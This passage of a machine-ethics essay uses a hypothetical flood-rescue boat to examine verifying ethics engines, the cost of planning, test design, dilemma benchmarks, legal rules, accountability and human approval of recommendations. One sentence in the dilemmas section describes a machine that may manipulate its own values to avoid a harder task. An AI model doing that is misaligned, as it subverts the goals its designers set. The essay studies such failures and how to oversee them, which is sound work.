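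That proof depends on each outcome happening at most once per action. The engine adds up the danger scores of all the humans. On Winfield's scale, three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10. If the engine counted each person in a crowd separately, it would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a collision, and the property would be false.

The program they verified also differs from the one that drove the robots. It follows the published if-then rule, whereas the original code chose moves by a weighted sum of danger and distance. The original code could therefore contain a mistake in those weights despite the proof. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* warns that even a small typing error in this kind of code could reverse a robot's priorities.

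Even a perfect proof about the real code would not show that the rule itself is right. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, distinguish mistakes in coding a rule from mistakes in the rule, and model checking mostly finds the first kind. For the flood engine, a checker could prove that the boat never goes to one house when another has a higher score. The proof would hold equally well for the most-lives rule, for leximin and for a rule that counts executives twice, even if somebody had swapped the girl's and the ill man's columns. *Formal Raising* (2026) says only that earlier proofs show a machine picks the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". A comment quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* says only that Winfield's robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, not that it can choose the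 right action.

A proof can also succeed because nothing happens. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) sets out rules for using people's financial data to monitor their mental health. A solver found the rules consistent, but in its example nobody collected or used any data, so the rules had nothing to forbid. The researchers therefore tested violations one by one and checked that the rules allow data collection when it meets every requirement. Similarly, a boat that never leaves its mooring breaks no rule about where it may go, so the flood engine needs a separate proof that it launches the boat whenever doing so could help someone, and that proof would fail for Leben's printed code.

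Checking can be slow. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, one team took four days to verify four properties of an unmanned aircraft. That is acceptable before an engine goes into service, but too long to wait if its rules change during a flood. Dennis and Fisher suggest separating the part that applies the moral rule from the parts that gather evidence, so that designers can verify that part on its own. An ethics engine with a payoff table already has this structure.

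### When there are too many plans

Winfield's loop had a strict time limit of half a second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover 300 simulated seconds in that time, enough to test 30 moves for ten seconds each. Simulating each move for twenty seconds would have left time for only 15.

If the flood boat could make several trips, the engine would have to compare whole routes, and the number of routes rises extremely fast. With n houses, the boat could visit 2ⁿ − 1 different sets of houses. The order also matters, because people's chances fall while they wait, and the number of ordered routes grows roughly in proportion to n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

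| Houses | Sets of houses | Ordered routes | Time at 60 routes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 | A quarter of a second |
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 1 second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 1.9 days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 billion years |

A faster computer only postpones the problem. At a billion routes per second, twenty houses would still take about 210 years.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses this kind of analysis to examine which moral theories a machine could follow. Theories based on rules and theories based on outcomes both lead to problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. One such problem is calculating exact probabilities in a large Bayesian network, and even approximating them is hard in general. Small or chain-like networks are much easier, and the triage team's network of nine signs is small. Finding the best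 plan with incomplete information and no end date is harder still, because no algorithm can do it in general. Stenseke overstates the difficulty in one illustration, since checking every combination of 60 salad ingredients at a billion per second would take about 37 years, not 37 billion.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best result their resources allow. This is sound, but it is a weak objection to building a rescue engine. Human dispatchers can't compare billions of routes either, and Stenseke's results concern the hardest cases, while many floods involve few boats and houses.

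The choice of moral rule makes little difference to the computing time. Stenseke compares maximising expected value with maximin, and both methods process each outcome once. With maximin, the engine can sometimes stop early. Once it has calculated that going to House C leaves nobody below 10%, it can reject House A as soon as it calculates the ill man's 2%, without working out anyone else's chance. A rule that adds the chances together usually needs all four figures.

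The time a robot spends planning matters morally because people's chances of survival can fall while it plans. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) includes a story about a machine that is still calculating every consequence while a building burns. If each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point for each of the two people in House B, the robot must find a plan that is better by 0.2 expected lives to make up for ten more minutes of planning.

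The usual answer is to approximate. The first version of Winfield's engine tried every point on its grid, but Dennis and Fisher report that the humanoid version sampled only some of the options. An engine that samples can miss the best plan. Some approximate methods guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best, but Stenseke notes that the distance can be large. A guarantee of at least half the best result would allow a plan that saves 50 people when another would save 100, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

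Approximation is a further problem for rules that favour the worst-off person, because they depend on the lowest estimate. Suppose twenty people in one house each have a 30% chance of surviving without the boat, and a man on his own has 25%. The boat would raise the chance of anyone it reached to 90%, so under leximin it should go to the man. But if the engine estimates each chance from 100 simulated floods, the estimates will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points, and the lowest of the twenty will average about 21%. If the errors are independent, the engine will send the boat to the larger group roughly three times in four. Many people would prefer that result, but the engine reaches it only because larger groups contain more underestimates. If an engine adds up the chances instead, the errors tend to cancel out.

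### A test procedure

A designer who has verified the code still needs to run the whole engine on many cases, and should write down the expected result of each test beforehand.

The first test is to swap traits that should not matter, such as names, skin colours or the letters of the houses, and check that the choice stays the same. The tester should start from the camera images, where skin tone may affect the readings. Starting from the payoff table makes the test too easy to pass, since an engine that never receives a person's race cannot respond to it there. Reordering the rows can also expose a program that should draw lots between two equal rows but always keeps the first, and so always favours House A.

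Next, the tester should improve one person's prospects and check the direction of any change. If the girl's chance without the boat rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the life-years she would gain fall from 37.5 to 15, and the boat should go to House B instead. If her chance with the boat rises, no rule should become less likely to save her. People disagree about the right direction in some cases. Under Leben's rule, the boat goes to the ill man if he is given perfect health before the flood and his other figures stay the same, because he then has more to lose. A tester who had not written down an expectation might accept that result, or its opposite, without thinking.

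The estimates themselves are uncertain, so the tester should vary them within their likely error and count how often the decision changes. Suppose the six survival chances in the flood, with and without the boat for each house, could each be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction. Varying one at a time gives 12 cases, and setting every figure to its high or low value gives 64. (No chance can fall below zero, and the two people in House B share the same figures.)

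| Rule | Original choice | Changed decisions, one figure at a time | Changed decisions, all figures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | House B | 0 of 12 | 0 of 64 |
| Most life-years | House A | 0 of 12 | 4 of 64 |
| Leximin on survival chances | House C | 2 of 12 | 28 of 64 |
| Leximin on losses since before the flood | House A | 0 of 12 | 0 of 64 |

Testing one figure at a time would have missed the weakness in the life-years rule. Leximin on survival chances is the least stable because it depends on whether the girl's 0.10 is really higher than the ill man's 0.02, and errors of ten points can easily reverse that. A stable rule can still be wrong, since a boat that always went to House A would score zero in both columns. But if a decision changes in nearly half the cases, the crew should know that before they rely on it.

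The tester should run separate tests on awkward tables: one with two identical rows, one in which everyone loses something, one in which a person will die whatever happens, and one in which two losses should be equal but differ by a rounding error. The tester should also remove an option that would have lost anyway, because removing it changes the winner under some composite scores and tolerances. Winfield's third trial suggests another test, which is to run the engine repeatedly on a near tie while the boat is moving, add small random errors to the boat's position, and count how often the boat turns round.

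The last check compares the machine's choices with those of experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the comparison behind the GenEth results as an "ethical Turing test". Unlike GenEth's test, this check should use only new cases and outside experts. Measuring how often the experts agree with one another also helps, because a machine can hardly match all of them if they disagree. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, since a match on 18 of 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A mismatch shows only that the machine and the expert differ, so someone still has to examine the reasons on both sides.

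### Famous dilemmas as tests

Many researchers have used a shorter test, checking whether their program can resolve a well-known dilemma. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Vivek Nallur calls these dilemmas "whetstones" and finds that they are the most popular way to evaluate such machines. Only three of the ten systems he compares had been tested in a user study.

Nallur reports several criticisms of using dilemmas as tests. The dilemmas may illustrate only one kind of decision, apply to few fields and reflect the biases of the engineers who chose them. More seriously, they may not be suitable as tests at all. He expects engineers to keep using them anyway, because engineers need an objective benchmark and nobody has proposed another.

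The deeper criticism seems right for the trolley problem. The problem offers two actions, so a program that chooses at random will give the desired answer half the time, and one that always steers towards the smaller group will give it every time. Since people disagree about the answer, passing shows only that the machine did what its designers wanted. Keeling's defence of unlikely cases does not remove this difficulty, because it is about testing moral rules, which a philosopher can do without building a robot.

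Dilemmas are more useful when everyone can recognise a failure, even without a theory of ethics. One on Nallur's list, "Cake or Death", concerns a machine that is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill someone but can learn which. Depending on how its designers set up the learning, it may manipulate its own values to avoid the harder task, which is clearly a fault. Failure was also clear in Winfield's third trial, where his team would have accepted the rescue of either H or H2, but the robot often rescued neither.

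A set of dilemmas also leaves out most of what the machine has to do. Stenseke points out that philosophers construct dilemmas to find where moral theories disagree, and so overlook the far larger number of cases where the theories agree. In his thesis, he says he gave up an early plan for general moral benchmarks because machines built for different settings are too hard to compare. In an earlier paper, he was more hopeful about benchmarks for a single field, and Nallur suggests developing ethics for one field at a time.

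For a rescue boat, such a benchmark should consist mostly of easy cases, because an engine that gets these wrong is not ready for a dilemma. For example, one house has people in it and the others are empty, or one person is drowning while everyone else is safe on a roof. In each case, every rule discussed so far would send the boat to the same place.

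## Who may set the rule and who answers for it

When the rules conflict, someone has to choose one before the flood. A designer who programs an engine to save the most lives makes that choice for every boat that runs the program, perhaps years before anyone is in the water, whereas a lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers decides within seconds and may never face such a choice again.

### When a judgment becomes a policy

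Suppose human crews facing the flood would go to House B 70% of the time and to House A the other 30%. Over a thousand floods, they would save 990 extra lives. An engine that always went to House B would save 1,200, and one that always went to House C, as leximin on survival chances requires, would save 480. If saving the most lives is the right aim, replacing the crews with an engine would save 210 more lives if its designers chose the right rule and 510 fewer if they chose leximin. If the designers might choose either of those two rules, the engine would be expected to save more lives than the crews only if the chance that they chose correctly is above about 71%.

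A different aim would give different figures, but human judgment would still limit the damage because crews don't all make the same mistake. However, an agency that finds a mistake in its engine can fix it on every boat overnight.

The designers work as a committee with months to think, so they also lack the excuse of a lifeguard who panics and swims to the wrong person. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by fourteen experts whom the German transport minister appointed to write guidelines for driverless cars, explains that a driver can have a similar excuse. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily to blame. Courts decide on blame afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and the commission doubts that anyone could turn such verdicts into instructions for a machine.

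Still, an engine may be more like the rules that rescue services already write in advance for people to follow than like a lifeguard's split-second choice. Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for assessing casualties by drone. It sorts people by major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life, and has a separate "violet" category because nobody can ethically declare a death from a distance. Such a protocol settles much of who gets help first before any supervisor looks at a screen. An engine needs at least as much justification as this kind of protocol. It probably needs somewhat more, because a human crew would notice if following the protocol meant abandoning three people to raise a fourth person's chance from 2% to 3%, while an engine would carry out the rule without noticing.

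The Ethics Commission suggests that programming a car to minimise the number of victims might be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The rule would then be in everyone's interest because nobody yet knows who will lose by it, as with Taurek's islanders, who owned their rescue ship together. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

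The flood boat fails this condition if "equally" is taken literally. Sending it to House B raises each 70-year-old's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and nobody else's, and people who live alone, like the few islanders in the south, know beforehand that they are likely to lose. Drawing lots between the houses comes much closer to meeting the condition, with gains of 17 points for the girl, 20 for each 70-year-old and 16 for the ill man, but it saves fewer people. A weaker condition would require only that everyone be better off than with no boat. The most-lives rule meets it, since the boat still comes to someone living alone when no larger group is waiting. Almost every other rule meets it too, so it gives an agency little help in choosing.

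The public can read a written rule before an emergency, an advantage Leben insists on. He contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, whose engineers could trace why it made a move, with AlphaGo, which won a game of Go in 2016 after a move that no human expert would have made and that its engineers could not explain. A comparable move by a medical robot might be a brilliant new treatment or a serious error, and he would accept a less powerful engine to be able to tell which. Publishing the rule also has a drawback, because people who know that the boat goes to the largest group have a reason to exaggerate how many of them are in the house.

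### Engineers or the public

Leben would leave the choice of rule to whoever can solve the problem best. As a moral realist, he thinks moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anybody believes. He compares this to building bridges. Engineers can learn from the bridges of many cultures, but no culture's opinion makes a bridge stand up. He thinks that if programmers only sampled people's intuitions, every group would lobby for its own and the machine would have no consistent principle.

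His best argument again draws on slavery. A nineteenth-century plantation owner would have seen a robot that freed his slaves as a villain, and freeing them was illegal in most southern states. A public body that followed the views of voters at the time might have programmed robots to guard the slaves.

But that public body would have excluded the slaves. Its failure supports giving everyone affected a say at least as much as it supports giving engineers the final word. Realism also doesn't show who has found the right answer. Leben himself replaced his first rule with a better one about a year later, and philosophers who agree that there is a truth about the flood still disagree about which house to choose. Engineers don't decide alone where to build a real bridge or how much risk of collapse the town should accept.

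People who favour public procedures start from this disagreement. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues report on a 2016 seminar whose participants worried that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another. The German commission wanted manufacturers' guidance on programming to be made public and reviewed by an independent body. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues suggest that a program could find the hidden criteria in doctors' past triage decisions, but that ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, should decide which criteria are sound. People who lose out under a rule set this way may still think it wrong, but they had a chance to argue against it and can try to change it.

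Public bodies may fail to agree on a rule. The German commission included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It could not agree on what a machine should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them, and it asked for further studies. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) discussed unavoidable accidents in its opinion on driverless vehicles but made no specific recommendation about them.

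If the engine is better than the crews, delaying its use means more deaths. In the earlier illustration, the engine with the right rule saves 0.21 more lives per flood than the crews. In a country with 50 such floods a year, two years of consultation would therefore mean about 21 more deaths. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that banning machines until people agree would not encourage the discussion that might produce agreement. An agency could instead adopt a temporary rule with a fixed expiry date, publish its results and use the consultation to decide whether to renew it. This seems the best compromise, provided the agency can actually switch the engine off on that date.

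### Whether anyone can write the rule down

Another objection is that moral judgment doesn't consist of rules, so no procedure could produce an adequate rule. Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete formal version of common-sense morality, whose principles are vague, depend on context and conflict with one another.

In an example from Scanlon, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. If an engine adds up small pleasures, the enjoyment of enough viewers will outweigh Jones's pain. A designer can tell it to ignore benefits much smaller than the harm at stake, but then has to say how much smaller, and another awkward case will turn up just beyond that limit.

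One reply is that rules can take in much more than totals. Fisher and colleagues describe a format by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a moral theory is a function R. For any set of options S, R(S) is the set of options that are morally permitted. The designer supplies two things:

1. which properties of the options matter in each context;
2. a ranking of combinations of those properties.

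The properties can include whether an option keeps a promise or breaks a local norm, so the format covers far more than theories about outcomes. This answers the objection that only a theory such as utilitarianism can be programmed into a machine, but not the objection that the first list is endless, since somebody still has to fill it in for every context.

A rescue agency doesn't need a rule that covers every context, though. The Ethics Commission faced the same difficulty with its rule that a car should damage property rather than injure people. The rule fails if the property is a road tanker that spills its oil, or if the damage cuts off a city's electricity. The commission adopted it anyway, because it prevents the most harm in ordinary cases and engineers can already program it. An incomplete rule is also acceptable for a rescue boat if it covers the usual floods and the boat requests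 help in unusual cases, such as a house containing a prisoner and his guard.

Leben replies more impatiently, retelling the story of a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to look after his mother or fight in the French Resistance. Sartre told him that no general rule could settle it and that he must choose. Leben imagines the student answering with a sarcastic "Great, thanks." This is a fair complaint about moral advice, but the student was deciding how to live his own life and could take his time. People can prefer a published rule for sharing out a public boat without believing that rules capture all of morality.

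### Leaving the choice with people

Awad and colleagues report that Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. The German commission gave one reason for such caution, using the example of a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die to spare them. If a programmer makes that choice, the driver no longer decides whether to die, even if the programmer chooses correctly.

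That argument is much weaker in a rescue. Whether a crew or a program steers the boat, the four people in the flood don't decide where it goes. Nor are the crew members choosing between their own lives and someone else's. A person in House C might reasonably prefer that a human decide, but he gives up no control over his life if a program does.

A better reason is the risk that people will lose skill. Longo warns that people who only monitor a machine get less practice with hard cases, and so become worse at judging when to overrule it. An agency that automates every choice may have nobody competent to take over when the system fails. Longo cites triage experiments in which people stayed more involved and kept to ethical standards better when a machine advised them or took on delegated tasks than when it sorted casualties by itself.

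However, human judgment is less consistent than its defenders tend to assume. Awad and colleagues note that hospitals often appoint a triage officer, a clinician who isn't treating any of the patients, to reduce bias. Even then, the officers may follow principles they aren't aware of, differ greatly from one another and contradict themselves. A patient's survival can therefore depend on who is on duty, which is hard to defend as respect for moral judgment. Still, because officers choose differently, they avoid the risk of everyone following one bad rule.

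### What the law allows

German rules for driverless cars come closest to addressing these choices directly. They show what a legislature or an official commission might demand of a rescue boat, although they don't apply to boats.

The Ethics Commission rejected any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also rejected sacrificing one person to save several, citing a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not use innocent people as mere instruments to save others. But it saw a possible exception when the people are already in danger, a situation that closely matches a rescue dilemma. It thought it reasonable in that case to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths, though its members did not reach a consensus on this.

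The German government put part of this into a bill on autonomous driving, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). Under section 1e of the bill, a car's accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weight their lives by personal characteristics. According to the justice ministry's (Bundesministerium der Justiz) published text, the Road Traffic Act now includes the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle, which refers to the technical requirements in section 1e. The detailed regulation, the *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), was last changed in May 2026.

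If a ban on weighing personal traits applied to the flood boat, it would probably affect the rules as follows.

| Rule | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people, counting heads | Yes | It uses no personal traits |
| Save the most lives, using each person's survival chances | Doubtful | The estimates may depend on age or illness |
| Life-years, QALYs, youngest first, fair innings | No | Age or health changes how much a person counts |
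| Leximin or priority weighting on survival chances | Doubtful | The estimates may depend on age or illness |
| Leben's rule | Probably not | The ill man has less to lose because he was ill before the flood |
| Composite score | Depends on its criteria | Points for being young would break the ban |
| Drawing lots between houses | Yes | It uses no personal traits |
| Keeping a promise or an assignment | Yes | It depends on what the crew undertook to do |

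In doubtful cases, how the ban applies depends on whether a survival estimate counts as a personal trait. A strict reading would let the engine use the height of the water but not the man's illness. The engine would then have to treat a man whose chance of survival the boat could raise by one percentage point the same as a girl whose chance it could raise by fifty. A looser reading would allow any estimate of who will benefit, including one based on age or illness. In the flood, the most-lives rule sends the boat to House B on either reading. The ban alone permits drawing lots, but a requirement to reduce harm would count against doing so.

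The bill also requires a car that reaches the limits of its system to switch on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place possible. Stopping is usually safe for a car but would be dangerous for a rescue boat, so the boat's ethics engine needs a different fallback, such as continuing to the last house that a dispatcher approved.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the subject. Longo explains that it classes systems for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. An engine that chose where to send the flood boat would probably count as a dispatch system. The oversight requirement doesn't favour any of the rules in the table, since a person can supervise leximin as easily as a lottery.

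### Who answers for what

Leben deliberately does not address who should be held responsible when a robot misbehaves. An agency has to address it, because everyone involved can blame someone else. The designer built what the agency ordered, the agency relied on expert advice, and the dispatcher followed the recommendation on the screen. Drawing on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, Longo lists four responsibility gaps that can result: nobody can fairly be blamed, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no answer from its institutions, and nobody feels responsible for preventing the next failure.

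The German bill reduces these gaps by assigning tasks beforehand. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car against attack throughout its working life, write a manual and offer training. The keeper, who is roughly the owner, must maintain the systems and provide a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a human who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

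A similar division for the flood boat might look like this.

| Who | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the engine estimates survival, handles ties and reports uncertainty | Coding errors, untested cases, limits they knew about and kept quiet |
| Rescue agency | The moral rule, its weights, and when a boat may leave its assignment | The choice of rule, staff training, and continuing to use a faulty engine |
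| Dispatcher | Whether the facts are right and whether to overrule this recommendation | Ignoring a clear mistake they had the time and information to correct |

The agency should be responsible for the moral rule even if the designer suggested it, because the agency answers to the public and the designer may be a company in another country. One named official should sign for the rule. Longo reports a similar condition in the literature on "meaningful human control", that at least one person in the chain must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it.

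Compensation is a separate matter from blame. In a 2026 paper, the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, distinguishes the keeper's liability, which doesn't depend on fault, from the driver's, which does. Strict liability like the keeper's would suit a case in which the boat ran over a canoe. It fits poorly if the boat went elsewhere and the girl in House A died, because the river killed her.

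The Ethics Commission compared driverless cars to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that malfunctions is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to make the airbag safe. Under a rescue rule, however, someone will be left behind even when every part works properly. If a girl is left behind, her parents may have nobody to sue, which makes it more important that somebody has a duty to explain the decision to them.

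### What to record and how to object

The German bill lists thirteen kinds of data that the keeper must store, including the car's position and speed, the software version, the weather and any commands from outside. The car has to record them when, for example, a supervisor intervenes or there is an accident or near miss. These data show what a car did, but not which alternatives it rejected or why. Fisher and colleagues report that the seminar's participants wanted some machines to carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decisions for later investigators.

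For the flood boat, the record should contain:

- the whole payoff table at the time of the choice, with the source and time of each estimate;
- the version of the rule, and the score of every house, including those it rejected;
- the result of any random draw;
- what the dispatcher saw, did and gave as a reason.

Suppose the agency uses the most-lives rule and the boat goes to the girl. If the record gives only the destination, an investigator may conclude that the engine broke its rule. The full table might show that a faulty sensor put each 70-year-old's chance of surviving without the boat at 0.80 instead of 0.30. House B would have scored 0.20, so the engine applied its rule correctly to a bad estimate. The agency should fix the sensor and leave the rule alone.

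Longo, following the philosopher Maureen Sie, proposes that reviewers also distinguish three kinds of human failure: the person was overloaded or not competent, knowingly broke a rule, or reasonably disagreed with the rule. A dispatcher who sent the boat to the girl because she thought a child should come first is an example of the third. Punishing her as if she had been careless would hide a disagreement that the agency needs to hear about.

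People whom the engine ranks low can object at three points. The first is before a flood, when anyone can challenge the rule. An objection to the rule itself can save the person who makes it only at this point. People who live alone or have a serious illness are scattered and may not know the rule affects them, so they need organisations to speak for them. Longo argues the same about marginalised groups in general.

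During the flood, there is only time to correct facts. The ill man might report that the water has reached his bed, and the engine can update his chances immediately. Relying on calls favours people with a working telephone and a confident manner, and some callers will exaggerate. The dispatcher could ask every caller the same few questions and mark the answers as unconfirmed, but people who can't call will still be at a disadvantage.

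Afterwards, survivors and relatives should be able to see the record and take it to a reviewer outside the agency. The reviewer needs the power to order a change, so that a complaint can lead to a remedy as well as an explanation. The Ethics Commission proposed a federal office to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles, and a rescue service could use a similar office. It should also examine a random sample of cases in which nobody complained, because the people with the strongest grounds for complaint may be dead, and those who lived alone may have no one to ask questions for them.

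### Whether human approval is a real check

Many agencies would probably want a dispatcher to approve each recommendation before the boat moves. Longo cites work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues on what an effective supervisor needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A dispatcher with ten seconds and a coloured map can change the outcome but has very little of the relevant information. She will tend to approve whatever the screen shows, and if the rescue goes badly, she will be the nearest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

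Requiring a dispatcher to approve the engine's recommendations can make the results worse. Suppose the engine recommends the wrong house in 5% of floods. A hurried dispatcher catches 30% of these mistakes but also overrules 4% of the correct recommendations, so the share of wrong choices rises to 7.3%.

| | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's mistakes that get through | 5.0% | 3.5% |
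| Correct recommendations overruled | 0% | 3.8% |
| Wrong destinations in all | 5.0% | 7.3% |

With these figures, approval helps only if the dispatcher overrules fewer than about 1.6% of correct recommendations. In general, if e is the engine's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and f the share of correct recommendations she overrules, approval reduces mistakes only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

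So the better the engine is, the more careful the dispatcher has to be for her approval to be worth having.

Waiting for her also puts lives at risk. If each minute of delay loses 0.02 lives at House B, as in the earlier example about planning time, a half-minute wait loses 0.01. Suppose she never overrules a correct recommendation, and each mistake she catches saves 0.70 lives, the difference between going to House B and going to House A. Catching 30% of the mistakes then saves 0.0105 lives per flood, barely more than the wait loses.

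The boat could leave at once while she checks the engine's choice, and carry on if she doesn't answer. She should concentrate on what the engine has no data on, such as a second boat or a caller's report that a house has collapsed, instead of repeating its arithmetic. This gives her a useful job and loses little time, unless the houses are in opposite directions and the boat takes long to turn round.

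It also means that people have most of their control before the flood, when the agency chooses the rule and its limits, and after it, when reviewers read the record. Longo would leave rescue priorities to human judgment, and an agency can respect that by having people set the priorities in advance. Telling the public that a dispatcher decides each case would be misleading if she has only ten seconds to do it.

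An agency can test how well its dispatchers' approval guards against mistakes by planting some in exercises, such as swapping the figures for two houses, and counting how many the dispatchers catch. If they approve nearly all of the planted mistakes, the agency should stop relying on their approval as a safeguard, and it should not blame them when a real mistake gets through.
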